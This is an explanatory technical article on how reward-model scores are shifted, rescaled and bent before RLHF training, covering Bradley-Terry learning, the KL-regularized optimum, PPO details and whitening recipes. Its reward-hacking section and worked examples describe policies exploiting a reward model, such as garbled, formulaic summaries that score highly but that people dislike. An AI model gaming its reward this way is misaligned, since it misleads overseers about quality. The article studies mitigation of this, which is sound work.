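# Rescaling reward-model scores before reinforcement learning: whitening, centering and log-sigmoid transforms

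## How a reward score is learned and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward behavior that people like but that is hard to write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it can follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

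The score in that last stage has no natural zero, and its spread differs from one reward model to the next, so engineers often adjust it before use. They subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, compare it with the score of another answer, or pass it through a function that flattens out at high scores. To understand what these adjustments change, one has to know how the score is learned and how the training algorithm uses it.

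### From comparisons to a score

People are not good at grading texts on an absolute scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) had labelers pick the best of four texts because they had struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers in early experiments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and pairs have since become the usual format.

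A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the raw score r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) read this score only at the marker that ends the text. In one of their samples, the layer gave −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end marker, so the score is 0.65. The earlier values have no meaning as rewards because the training loss uses only the final one.

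To learn from comparisons, the model needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports results. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the chance that one beats the other is its share of their combined strength. With strength written as e to the power of the score, this becomes

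P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

A few values give a feel for the units.

| Score gap in favor of y₁ | Predicted chance that a labeler prefers y₁ | Loss if the labeler picks y₁ | Loss if the labeler picks y₂ |
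|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

When the reward model makes a confident prediction that turns out wrong, the loss is roughly equal to the gap between the two responses' scores, but a confident correct prediction lowers the loss only slightly more than a moderately confident one.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about people that leads to this formula. Every response has a single true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. A Gaussian instead gives the older Thurstone model, which has a slightly different curve. The scores are measured relative to the spread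 of these differences, so one unit of score is roughly one unit of annotator disagreement.

### The zero point is arbitrary

Adding a constant C(x), the prompt offset, to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the gap between two scores, because the constant cancels in [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)]. The predicted probabilities and the loss also stay the same, so no number of same-prompt comparisons can distinguish the two versions of the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. The offset can be different for every prompt.

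Suppose a reward model scores two recipes for the same dish at 5.0 and 4.0, and two answers to a legal question at −3.0 and −4.0. Both gaps are 1 point, so the model predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scored response in each pair. The scores don't show whether the lower-scored recipe is better than the higher-scored legal answer. A score of zero doesn't mean that a response is neutral, and a negative score doesn't mean that it is bad. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

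The trained network still gives each prompt some offset, but the comparisons don't determine it. Eisenstein's group wanted to take the median score from several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset, so they added a small training penalty to determine the offset. Comparing responses to different prompts would also fix the offsets relative to one another, leaving only one global constant free. Sun and colleagues argue that using only same-prompt pairs has no inherent advantage, though most datasets do so.

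### The spread is only half arbitrary

Multiplication is another matter. Double every score and a predicted 73% becomes 88%, so the loss changes.

In principle this fixes the spread completely. If a fraction p of labelers prefer y₁ and the score gap is Δ, the average loss is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)), which is smallest where σ(Δ) = p, that is, at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). The right gap therefore depends on how often labelers agree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists statistical results showing that maximum likelihood, the method behind the loss above, recovers the true parameters if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model.

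The rate at which people agree on comparisons gives a rough idea of how large the gaps between reward scores should be. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, give or take 4 percentage points, and labelers agreed with researchers on 77%. If every pair were equally hard and two people judged independently, 73% agreement would mean that each picks the favored summary about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. Real pairs vary a lot in difficulty, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It suggests that a well-calibrated reward model should score ordinary pairs of summaries one or two points apart rather than ten.

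Reward models do not reliably learn score gaps that match how often people prefer one response to another. Sun's group point out that each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, so each pair has a single label rather than a measured split such as 73% to 27%. If the network is flexible enough to order every training pair correctly, then doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further. Statisticians call such data separated. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* covers the classical version of the problem, in which complete separation leaves no finite best estimate and the fitted probabilities of the observed outcomes reach 1.

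So the spread depends partly on when training stops. Lambert reports that reward models are most commonly trained for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting, and Ziegler and colleagues also used a single pass in 2019. The spread also depends on regularization. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities that drift to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a term to the loss that restrains the growth of the score gap. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically even if the spread of one's scores is several times the other's.

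It is less clear how much this hurts in practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training recipes, notes that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges. Its reinforcement learning runs used the raw scores and were "quite robust to such variation".

### The objective: score minus distance

If the only goal were a high score, the model would drift toward whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Training maximizes

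E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the current policy π writes, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the KL coefficient.

KL divergence measures how far the current policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference policy's. Each response sampled from the current policy contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of these contributions over many responses. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and never negative, although a single response can contribute a negative amount. It is measured in nats, so a response that training has made ten times more likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The largest contributions come from text that the reference policy would almost never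 produce.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the story-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the labelers judged only style, and the KL penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

β is an exchange rate between nats and points of score. At β = 0.05, a policy that has moved 10 nats from its reference pays half a point. Whether half a point is a lot depends entirely on the spread. For a reward model whose good and bad responses sit one point apart it is a serious price, and for one whose responses sit ten points apart it is small change. (The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, in which the scores appear only after division by β.) Hand-set penalties have the same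 weakness. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives truncated responses a fixed reward of −10, for example, and how harsh that is also depends on the range of the other scores.

Published values of β are hard to compare for this reason. Ziegler's group used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported poor results at 0 and 2 and the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* chose 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. It attributes the lower value to better reward models being harder to over-optimize, which allows a weaker penalty. That may well be right, but a different spread of scores would also change the best β.

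### What PPO does with the score

The classic algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of choices that worked out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Each token is one choice, based on the prompt and the text so far.

The reward model gives one score for a whole response, and PPO wants a reward for every token. The usual solution is to charge each token for its own share of the KL term and add the score at the last token only:

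- before the last token: reward = −β · [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]
- at the last token: the same charge, plus r(x, y)

If a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 1.2 and a score of 2.0, and β = 0.05, its token rewards are −0.02, +0.005 and 1.94. They add up to 1.925, which is the score minus β times the log-ratio of the whole response (1.5), because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

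PPO also needs an estimate of the expected reward. A second network, called the critic or value network, predicts the total reward still to come from a partial response. A token's advantage is the reward actually received from that token onward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 1.0 before the third token above, that token's advantage is 0.94, and the update makes the token more likely. Most implementations smooth this estimate over several steps with generalized advantage estimation. Once the critic has learned a prompt offset, the offset raises the reward and the prediction by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantage. Until then, it adds error to the advantage. Stiennon's group started their critic from the reward model's parameters, which presumably helps.

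PPO also uses clipping to restrain each update, whereas the KL penalty restrains the policy's total distance from the reference policy over the whole run. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the response. It then ignores any gain from pushing that ratio more than a set amount, often 20%, away from 1.

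Some algorithms apply the KL penalty outside the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several responses to the same prompt, usually adds it as a separate term in the loss. Dividing the rewards then shrinks only the score, whereas in PPO it can also shrink the KL penalty, depending on where in the code the division happens. Lambert adds that KL penalties have become less common overall with the move to reasoning models, which are often trained without them.

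### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, judged by other means, stalls or falls. Stiennon's group deliberately produced it by training a range of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. They then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, human preference for them fell while the predicted preference did not. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgment.

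One post in their examples came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended in a string of abuse and a plea for help. Summaries of quite different posts used the same misspellings and plea. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, which is perhaps part of why the reward model gave them high scores.

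A reward model can be accurate on the kind of text it was trained on and unreliable elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same summarization data. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, about 69% with a standard deviation under one point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move toward text where the reward model is unreliable, but it does not correct the model's errors there, and it penalizes good departures from the reference policy as well as bad ones.

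Rescaling the score is easy to try because it needs no new human data and only a few lines of code. Global whitening subtracts one mean and divides by one standard deviation, both computed before training begins. Other implementations normalize during training, with statistics that change as the policy does. Centering sets the score's zero point, using either one constant for all prompts or a separate value for each, such as the score of another response to the same prompt. Nonlinear transforms such as the log-sigmoid compress high scores, so a response that already scores well above its comparison gains little from scoring higher.

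## What shifting, rescaling and bending a score do to the optimum

For each prompt, the KL-regularized objective has a unique optimal probability distribution over responses, and a short formula gives it exactly in terms of the reference policy, the raw scores and β. Nobody can set a language model to this distribution directly, since it covers every possible text. But it is the target of training, so we can use the formula to check what an adjustment to the scores changes.

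### The optimal policy

The formula for the optimal policy π* is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting.

The proof takes a few lines. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses that the policy π writes, of

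r − β · log(π/π_ref).

Solving the formula above for the score gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Putting that in place of r, the π_ref terms cancel and the objective becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference policy and reward-model scores of 0, 2 and 6. C is a hack, so its score is far higher than people's opinion of it would justify. At β = 1, tilting multiplies A's probability by e⁰ = 1, B's by e² ≈ 7.4 and C's by e⁶ ≈ 403. The products are 0.6, 2.2 and 40.3, and dividing each by their sum gives about 1%, 5% and 94%, so the optimal policy produces the hack almost every time despite the KL penalty.

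Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive would give the same distribution.

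The three-response example works this way too. Subtracting 6 from every score leaves the optimum unchanged and turns the exponentials into probabilities of keeping a sample. A is kept about once in every 403 times it is drawn, B once in 55, and C always. Of the kept samples, 94% are C.

Korbak and his coauthors also point out that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, which is C in the example. With a very large β, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy.

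The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory and writes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. He also gives the condition for the optimum to exist, that Z must be finite. Z is always finite if the scores have an upper bound or if there are finitely many responses, as there are when response length is limited.

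### Adding a constant

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β).

Only the gap between the two scores appears, and a prompt offset C(x) cancels out of it. The offset therefore cannot affect the optimal policy, however much it varies from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to the scores of A, B and C multiplies all three products by about 22,000, so their shares stay at 1%, 5% and 94%.

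*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves this result. Conveniently, the part of the score that comparisons cannot determine also doesn't affect the optimum.

An experiment in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this. A policy trained for helpfulness on centered scores, with no other change, performed no differently from one trained on the raw scores.

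The constant has to be the same for every response to a prompt. A bonus that grows with length, for example, changes the gaps between scores and therefore the optimum. In problems with many steps, more kinds of change leave the optimum the same. One is potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to the reward at each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of such changes for policies of this exponential form. When a whole response is treated as a single step, potential shaping reduces to the prompt offset, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

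### Dividing by a constant

Dividing every score by s turns exp(r/β) into exp(r/(sβ)), which is what the raw scores would give with a KL coefficient of sβ. The effective KL coefficient is therefore s times the value in the configuration file.

| Scores for A, B, C | β | A | B | C | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | – | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 nats |
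| 0, 2, 6 (raw) | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1.95 nats |
| 10, 12, 16 (shifted) | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1.95 nats |
| 0, 1, 3 (halved) | 1 | 18% | 24% | 59% | 0.77 nats |
| 0, 2, 6 (raw) | 2 | 18% | 24% | 59% | 0.77 nats |

Halving the scores reduces the hack from 94% to 59%, exactly as doubling β would. The rescaling reduces reward hacking only in the sense that a stronger KL penalty does. The policy moves less toward everything the reward model scores highly, so it also shifts less toward B over A.

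Changing the learning rate does not undo this change of objective. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) studies training in which hints make successful answers more frequent, which can amplify the reward by some factor without changing the KL penalty. Kim and Barke simulated a small problem with exact gradients and factors from 1/16 to 64. When the factor was above 1, the objective with the amplified reward kept rising, but the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. When the factor was below 1, training leveled off at a much lower reward. The runs with amplified rewards reached a higher raw reward, so changing the objective isn't necessarily bad, but a training curve may not reveal the change. If training uses no KL penalty, the reward's scale affects only the speed and stability of training.

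A reported β means little without the spread of the scores it was used with, which is needed to convert β to another score scale. If one team's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and another's have a standard deviation of 4, the second team can match the first team's β = 0.05 by using β = 0.2, or by dividing its scores by 4 and keeping β = 0.05.

The same problem affects experiments that vary β. When *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowered β, overall performance dropped sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one. Part of that difference could come from the two reward models scoring on different scales.

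Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies at matched KL divergence instead of matched β. This required β values from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw helpfulness scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the transformed scores. If they had used the same β for both, the policy trained on transformed scores would have stayed closer to its reference, and the comparison would have confounded the effect of the transform with that of a stronger penalty.

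### Bending the scale

A curved function of the score changes some gaps between scores more than others. If the function is increasing, it preserves the ranking of responses, so any procedure that uses only the ranking, such as picking the best of 16 samples, gives the same result. The tilted optimum still changes because it depends on the size of the gaps.

Suppose a transform leaves scores up to 2 unchanged and counts every point above 2 as a quarter of a point. A, B and C then score 0, 2 and 3. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 12%, 46% and 42%, so B is the most likely response.

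With the raw scores, no value of β puts B ahead of both A and C. B overtakes A only if β is below 2/log 2, or about 2.9, and stays ahead of C only if β is above 4/log 3, or about 3.6. Raising β shrinks every score gap by the same proportion, so B falls behind A before it gets ahead of C. The bend shrinks C's score lead over B but keeps B's lead over A. This is the basic case for using a nonlinear transform against reward hacking.

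This works only if hacks have the highest scores. A hack with a score of 2 would be unaffected, and an excellent response that deserved its 6 would lose as much as C does.

It takes at least three responses to see the difference between bending and rescaling. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use an example about political bias to argue for reshaping rewards. A model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time. If the reward provider reports scores of 0 and 3 instead, that rises to 69%. But this change just subtracts 1 from each score and multiplies by 3, so keeping the original scores and setting β to 1/3 would have the same effect. Two responses have only one gap between their scores, and β can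 scale it to any size. The paper's method uses a separate threshold for each prompt, which no single β can reproduce.

Bending the scores also makes the prompt offset matter. If 10 is added to the scores of A, B and C before the same transform is applied, all three fall on the flattened part of the curve. Their transformed scores are 4, 4.5 and 5.5, and their shares at the optimum are 39%, 32% and 29%. The worst-scoring response is now the most common, although adding the same constant without the transform had no effect on the optimum. The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid are also sensitive to the offset, which is why their users subtract a reference score first.

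### Training that stops short of the optimum

Everything so far concerns π*, and real training runs may end far from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls limiting results like the Bayesian one only suggestive of what happens in practice. PPO and GRPO maximize surrogates that only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

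The small size of typical coefficients is another reason to doubt that training reaches the optimum. At β = 0.05, a one-point gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A response that the reference policy produces once in a hundred million samples would be more common at the optimum than the policy's usual answer if it scored one point higher. A training run that draws thousands or even millions of samples is unlikely to ever sample that response.

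The objective is also quite flat near the optimum. The formula from the proof shows that a policy falls short of the best possible value by β times its KL divergence from π*, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses it to measure that shortfall. In the example with raw scores and β = 1, the best possible value is 3.76. A policy that always writes C gets 3.70, so there is little pressure to bring back the missing 6% of A and B.

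Two training procedures with the same optimum can produce different policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each training stage with keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in stage i. Tilting a policy twice by exp(r/β) is the same as tilting it once by exp(2r/β), so the optimal policies agree at every stage if the earlier stages converged. In the experiments, lowering β this way worked better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets.

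The KL coefficient β may not even change the tradeoff between distance and quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. Across different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty acted like early stopping. If that holds generally, a rescaling that raises the effective KL coefficient can keep a policy from moving too far but can't make it better at a given distance. The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

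The spread of the scores also affects how fast the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives the initial policy's responses scores with low variance, both that score and the true reward rise slowly, however accurately the model ranks responses. Two runs with the same effective KL coefficient can therefore have made different amounts of progress when the training budget runs out.

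### Shifts and scales inside the algorithm

In PPO, a prompt offset cancels only once the critic has learned it. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a shift can change the Q-function, the total future reward expected after each choice, without changing the policy. If the critic starts near zero and the scores are 10, 12 and 16, even A, the lowest-scoring response, scores about 10 points above the critic's prediction, so the first updates make it more likely. A common setting called value clipping slows the correction by limiting how far the critic's prediction can move from its earlier value in each round of training. With a limit of 0.2, the critic needs roughly 50 rounds to learn an offset of 10.

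Until the critic learns the offset, the offset also makes the updates noisier. A policy-gradient method weights each sampled response by its score minus a baseline. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it strongly affects how much individual updates vary. At the first update in the example, the policy still equals the reference and the KL penalty is zero. The average gradient for C's logit, the number that sets C's probability before normalization, is 0.48 whatever the baseline. With the mean score as the baseline, single-sample estimates of this gradient have a standard deviation of about 1.3. With 10 added to every score and no baseline, the standard deviation is about 4.6, so an equally precise estimate needs about 13 times as many samples.

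Scale has similar side effects. Dividing both the scores and β by s divides the whole objective by s but leaves the optimum unchanged. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its steps hardly change. Fixed thresholds don't adjust to the new scale. A value-clipping limit of 0.2 is a tenth of the gap between A and B in raw scores, but a fifth of the gap after the scores are halved.

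These settings also interact. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested combinations of scaling, normalizing and clipping in PPO and found that adjustments to the advantage and to the value function conflicted. It reports that training could converge with either reward scaling and value clipping, or normalizing and clipping applied only to the reward and the advantage, and it advises against mixing the two setups. If adding whitening to a working setup improves the result, the cause may be a better β, a less noisy gradient or a threshold that now suits the scores.

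## Whitening with statistics fixed before training

Engineers who want scores with a known zero and a known spread can set both once, before reinforcement learning begins. They run the reward model over a calibration set, which is a collection of prompts with responses, and compute the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the scores. From then on, every response gets

(r(x, y) − μ)/s

instead of r(x, y). Because μ and s stay fixed, this is a shift followed by division by a constant. At the optimum, the shift has no effect and the division multiplies the effective KL coefficient by s.

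### Storing a gain and a bias

In a 2023 blog post about reproducing OpenAI's original code for language models, Huang and colleagues describe how that code does it. The reward model carries two extra numbers, a gain g and a bias b, and its output is g · r + b. The code first sets g to 1 and b to 0. It then draws prompts from the task's dataset, lets the pretrained language model complete them, scores the results and computes

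g = target standard deviation / measured standard deviation

b = target mean − g · measured mean.

With a target mean of 0 and a target standard deviation of 1, a measured mean of 3 and a measured standard deviation of 2.5 give g = 0.4 and b = −1.2, so a raw score of 5.5 becomes 1.0. The code runs this procedure before reward-model training and again afterward.

The critic in that code starts with all its output-layer weights at zero, so it initially predicts 0 for every text. Whitened scores average 0 on the initial policy's samples, so these predictions are correct on average.

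A known scale also makes hand-set rewards easier to interpret. In its story-continuation tasks, the 2019 code gives a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24. After whitening, that is one standard deviation below the average sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, the reward model itself scores about one sample in six below −1.

### How the recipes developed

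The practice is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of short video clips. They normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They considered this particularly appropriate because comparisons don't determine the average level of the rewards.

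These agents had no KL penalty, but the weight on their entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping behavior varied, played a role like β's. Christiano's group note that in Atari they could equivalently have adjusted the learning rates and the entropy bonus instead of rescaling the rewards. Rescaling let them keep the settings they used with the real game score.

In a game, even shifting the rewards by a constant can harm training if the agent can end an episode early. The agent collects a reward at every step, so a positive constant encourages it to stall and a negative one encourages it to quit. Christiano's group had removed variable-length episodes because endings leak information about the task, and this also made the shift harmless. A language model gets one score per response, so the problem doesn't arise as long as the shift applies only to that score.

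In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) normalized the reward model every 100,000 steps to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 over all the clips that annotators had compared so far. They chose 0.05 by experiment and describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward. Because zero is the average score of the labeled clips, the same clip gets a lower score as the agent improves and better clips enter the collection.

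Ziegler and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2019, normalizing rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over samples from the reference policy to keep the scale consistent across training. In their online runs, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random output layer, so raw scores from one version were not comparable with those from the next. The gain and bias stayed fixed only between retrainings.

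A year later, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average, but they didn't rescale the scores. They had also switched from continuous retraining to large batches of labels, which weakened Ziegler's reason for rescaling, although they don't give this as their motive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* does the same for InstructGPT, using a bias that brings the labelers' demonstrations to a mean score of 0. It justifies this by noting that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's loss.

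Shifted scores keep their meaning as log-odds. When Stiennon's group removed very short and very long reference summaries from their data, they checked that the discarded summaries scored more than 0.5 points worse on average, and interpreted this as being about e^0.5, or 1.6, times less likely to be preferred. Whitened scores can't be interpreted this way. If s is 2.5, a whitened gap of 1 is a raw gap of 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% preference, not the 73% you would get by treating the whitened gap as log-odds.

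*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, returns to rescaling. One of two reward models scores each response, and a sigmoid maps the score to a number between 0 and 1. Meta's team undid the sigmoid with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and then whitened the result, which amounts to whitening the raw scores. The logit restores differences at the top of the scale that the sigmoid had almost erased. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, but their logits, 4.6 and 6.9, are 2.3 apart. The team's stated reasons for the rescaling are stability and a proper balance with the KL penalty. They don't specify which responses they used to compute the mean and standard deviation, so they may have used batch statistics instead of fixed ones.

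| Recipe | Scores that average zero | Rescales? | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | The predicted rewards | Yes, to 1 or 0.05 | None |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | All labeled clips so far | Yes, to 0.05 | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Samples from the reference policy | Yes, to 1 | 0.03 to 0.1 in summarization |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Human reference summaries | No | 0.05 |
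| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labeler demonstrations | No | Best at about 0.01 to 0.02 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Not specified | Yes | 0.01 (7B and 13B), 0.005 (34B and 70B) |

### Choosing the calibration set

Samples from the reference policy are the natural choice for measuring the spread, because the policy generates the same kind of text when training starts. Setting their average score to zero also makes later scores easy to interpret. If the mean score later reaches 1.5, it has risen 1.5 standard deviations since training began.

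Zero can instead be set at the mean score of human demonstrations. A policy's mean score above zero then indicates that, by the reward model's estimate, its responses are better on average than what people wrote. Individual human responses can still score above or below zero. Huang and colleagues, in their 2024 reproduction of the summarization project, computed the mean over the human summaries and stored it as a bias in the reward model's output layer. For one post, by someone trying to forget his feelings for a friend, their largest reward model gave the human summary −1.66, the fine-tuned model's summary −3.42 and a PPO-trained model's summary 2.87. Their PPO code gives a fixed −1 to any summary that never ends, which on this post is higher than the score for either the human's or the fine-tuned model's complete summary.

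Preference data usually mixes texts from several sources, so its scores are too spread out for this purpose. Researchers on Stiennon's project agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were high-temperature samples from a single trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a supervised model and the other from a person. The rough conversion that turned 73% agreement into a score gap of 1.7 gives gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1 for these rates. Dividing by a standard deviation that includes the second kind of gap would leave the policy's samples with a spread well below 1.

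### Carrying β over between reward models

Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and training uses whitened scores with β = 0.05. The objective is the average of

(r − μ)/2.5 − 0.05 · log(π/π_ref).

Multiplying by 2.5 doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives

r − μ − 0.125 · log(π/π_ref).

So whitened scores at β = 0.05 act like raw scores at β = 0.125. A team that had tuned β = 0.05 on the raw scores and then added whitening would have to lower β to 0.02 to keep the same optimum. If the team left β unchanged, the penalty would be 2.5 times as strong.

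Whitening helps when the reward model changes. If a new model ranks and spaces responses the same way but its scores have a standard deviation of 1, its whitened scores are identical to the old ones, so β = 0.05 still gives the same optimum. With raw scores, the team would have to work out that β should change from 0.125 to 0.05.

In the 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues, leaving the scores unscaled made the effective KL penalty differ modestly between model sizes. They trained reward models of three sizes on the same data, with four random seeds each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter models, 1.36 at 2.8 billion and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. They shifted the scores without rescaling them and used β = 0.05 throughout, which is equivalent to 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026 respectively on whitened scores. Relative to the spread of the scores, the KL penalty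 was 40% stronger at 2.8 billion parameters than at 6.9 billion.

The spread varied even less between seeds of the same size, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. The mean score varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds for the 2.8-billion-parameter models. Rescaling therefore seems to be a small correction for reward models that share data and a training recipe. It should matter more when a team switches to a reward model trained by someone else.

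PPO runs can end very differently even when their reward models have similar score spreads. Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons with human-written ones, as judged by a GPT model. Some of the text was whole sentences with no spaces between words. The reward models of that size differed in spread by only about 5%, so whitening would hardly have changed the KL penalty for these two runs relative to the others.

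Ziegler and colleagues had also noticed that runs with whitened scores and equal β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they used a controller that adjusts β to reach a chosen KL. At each update, the controller computes how far the measured KL is from the target as a fraction of the target, limits that error to 20% either way, and changes β by a tenth of it. β can therefore change by at most 2% per update and needs about 35 updates to double. The gain hardly matters with such a controller. Halving the scores, for example, makes the KL fall below its target, and the controller then lowers β until the KL returns to the target.

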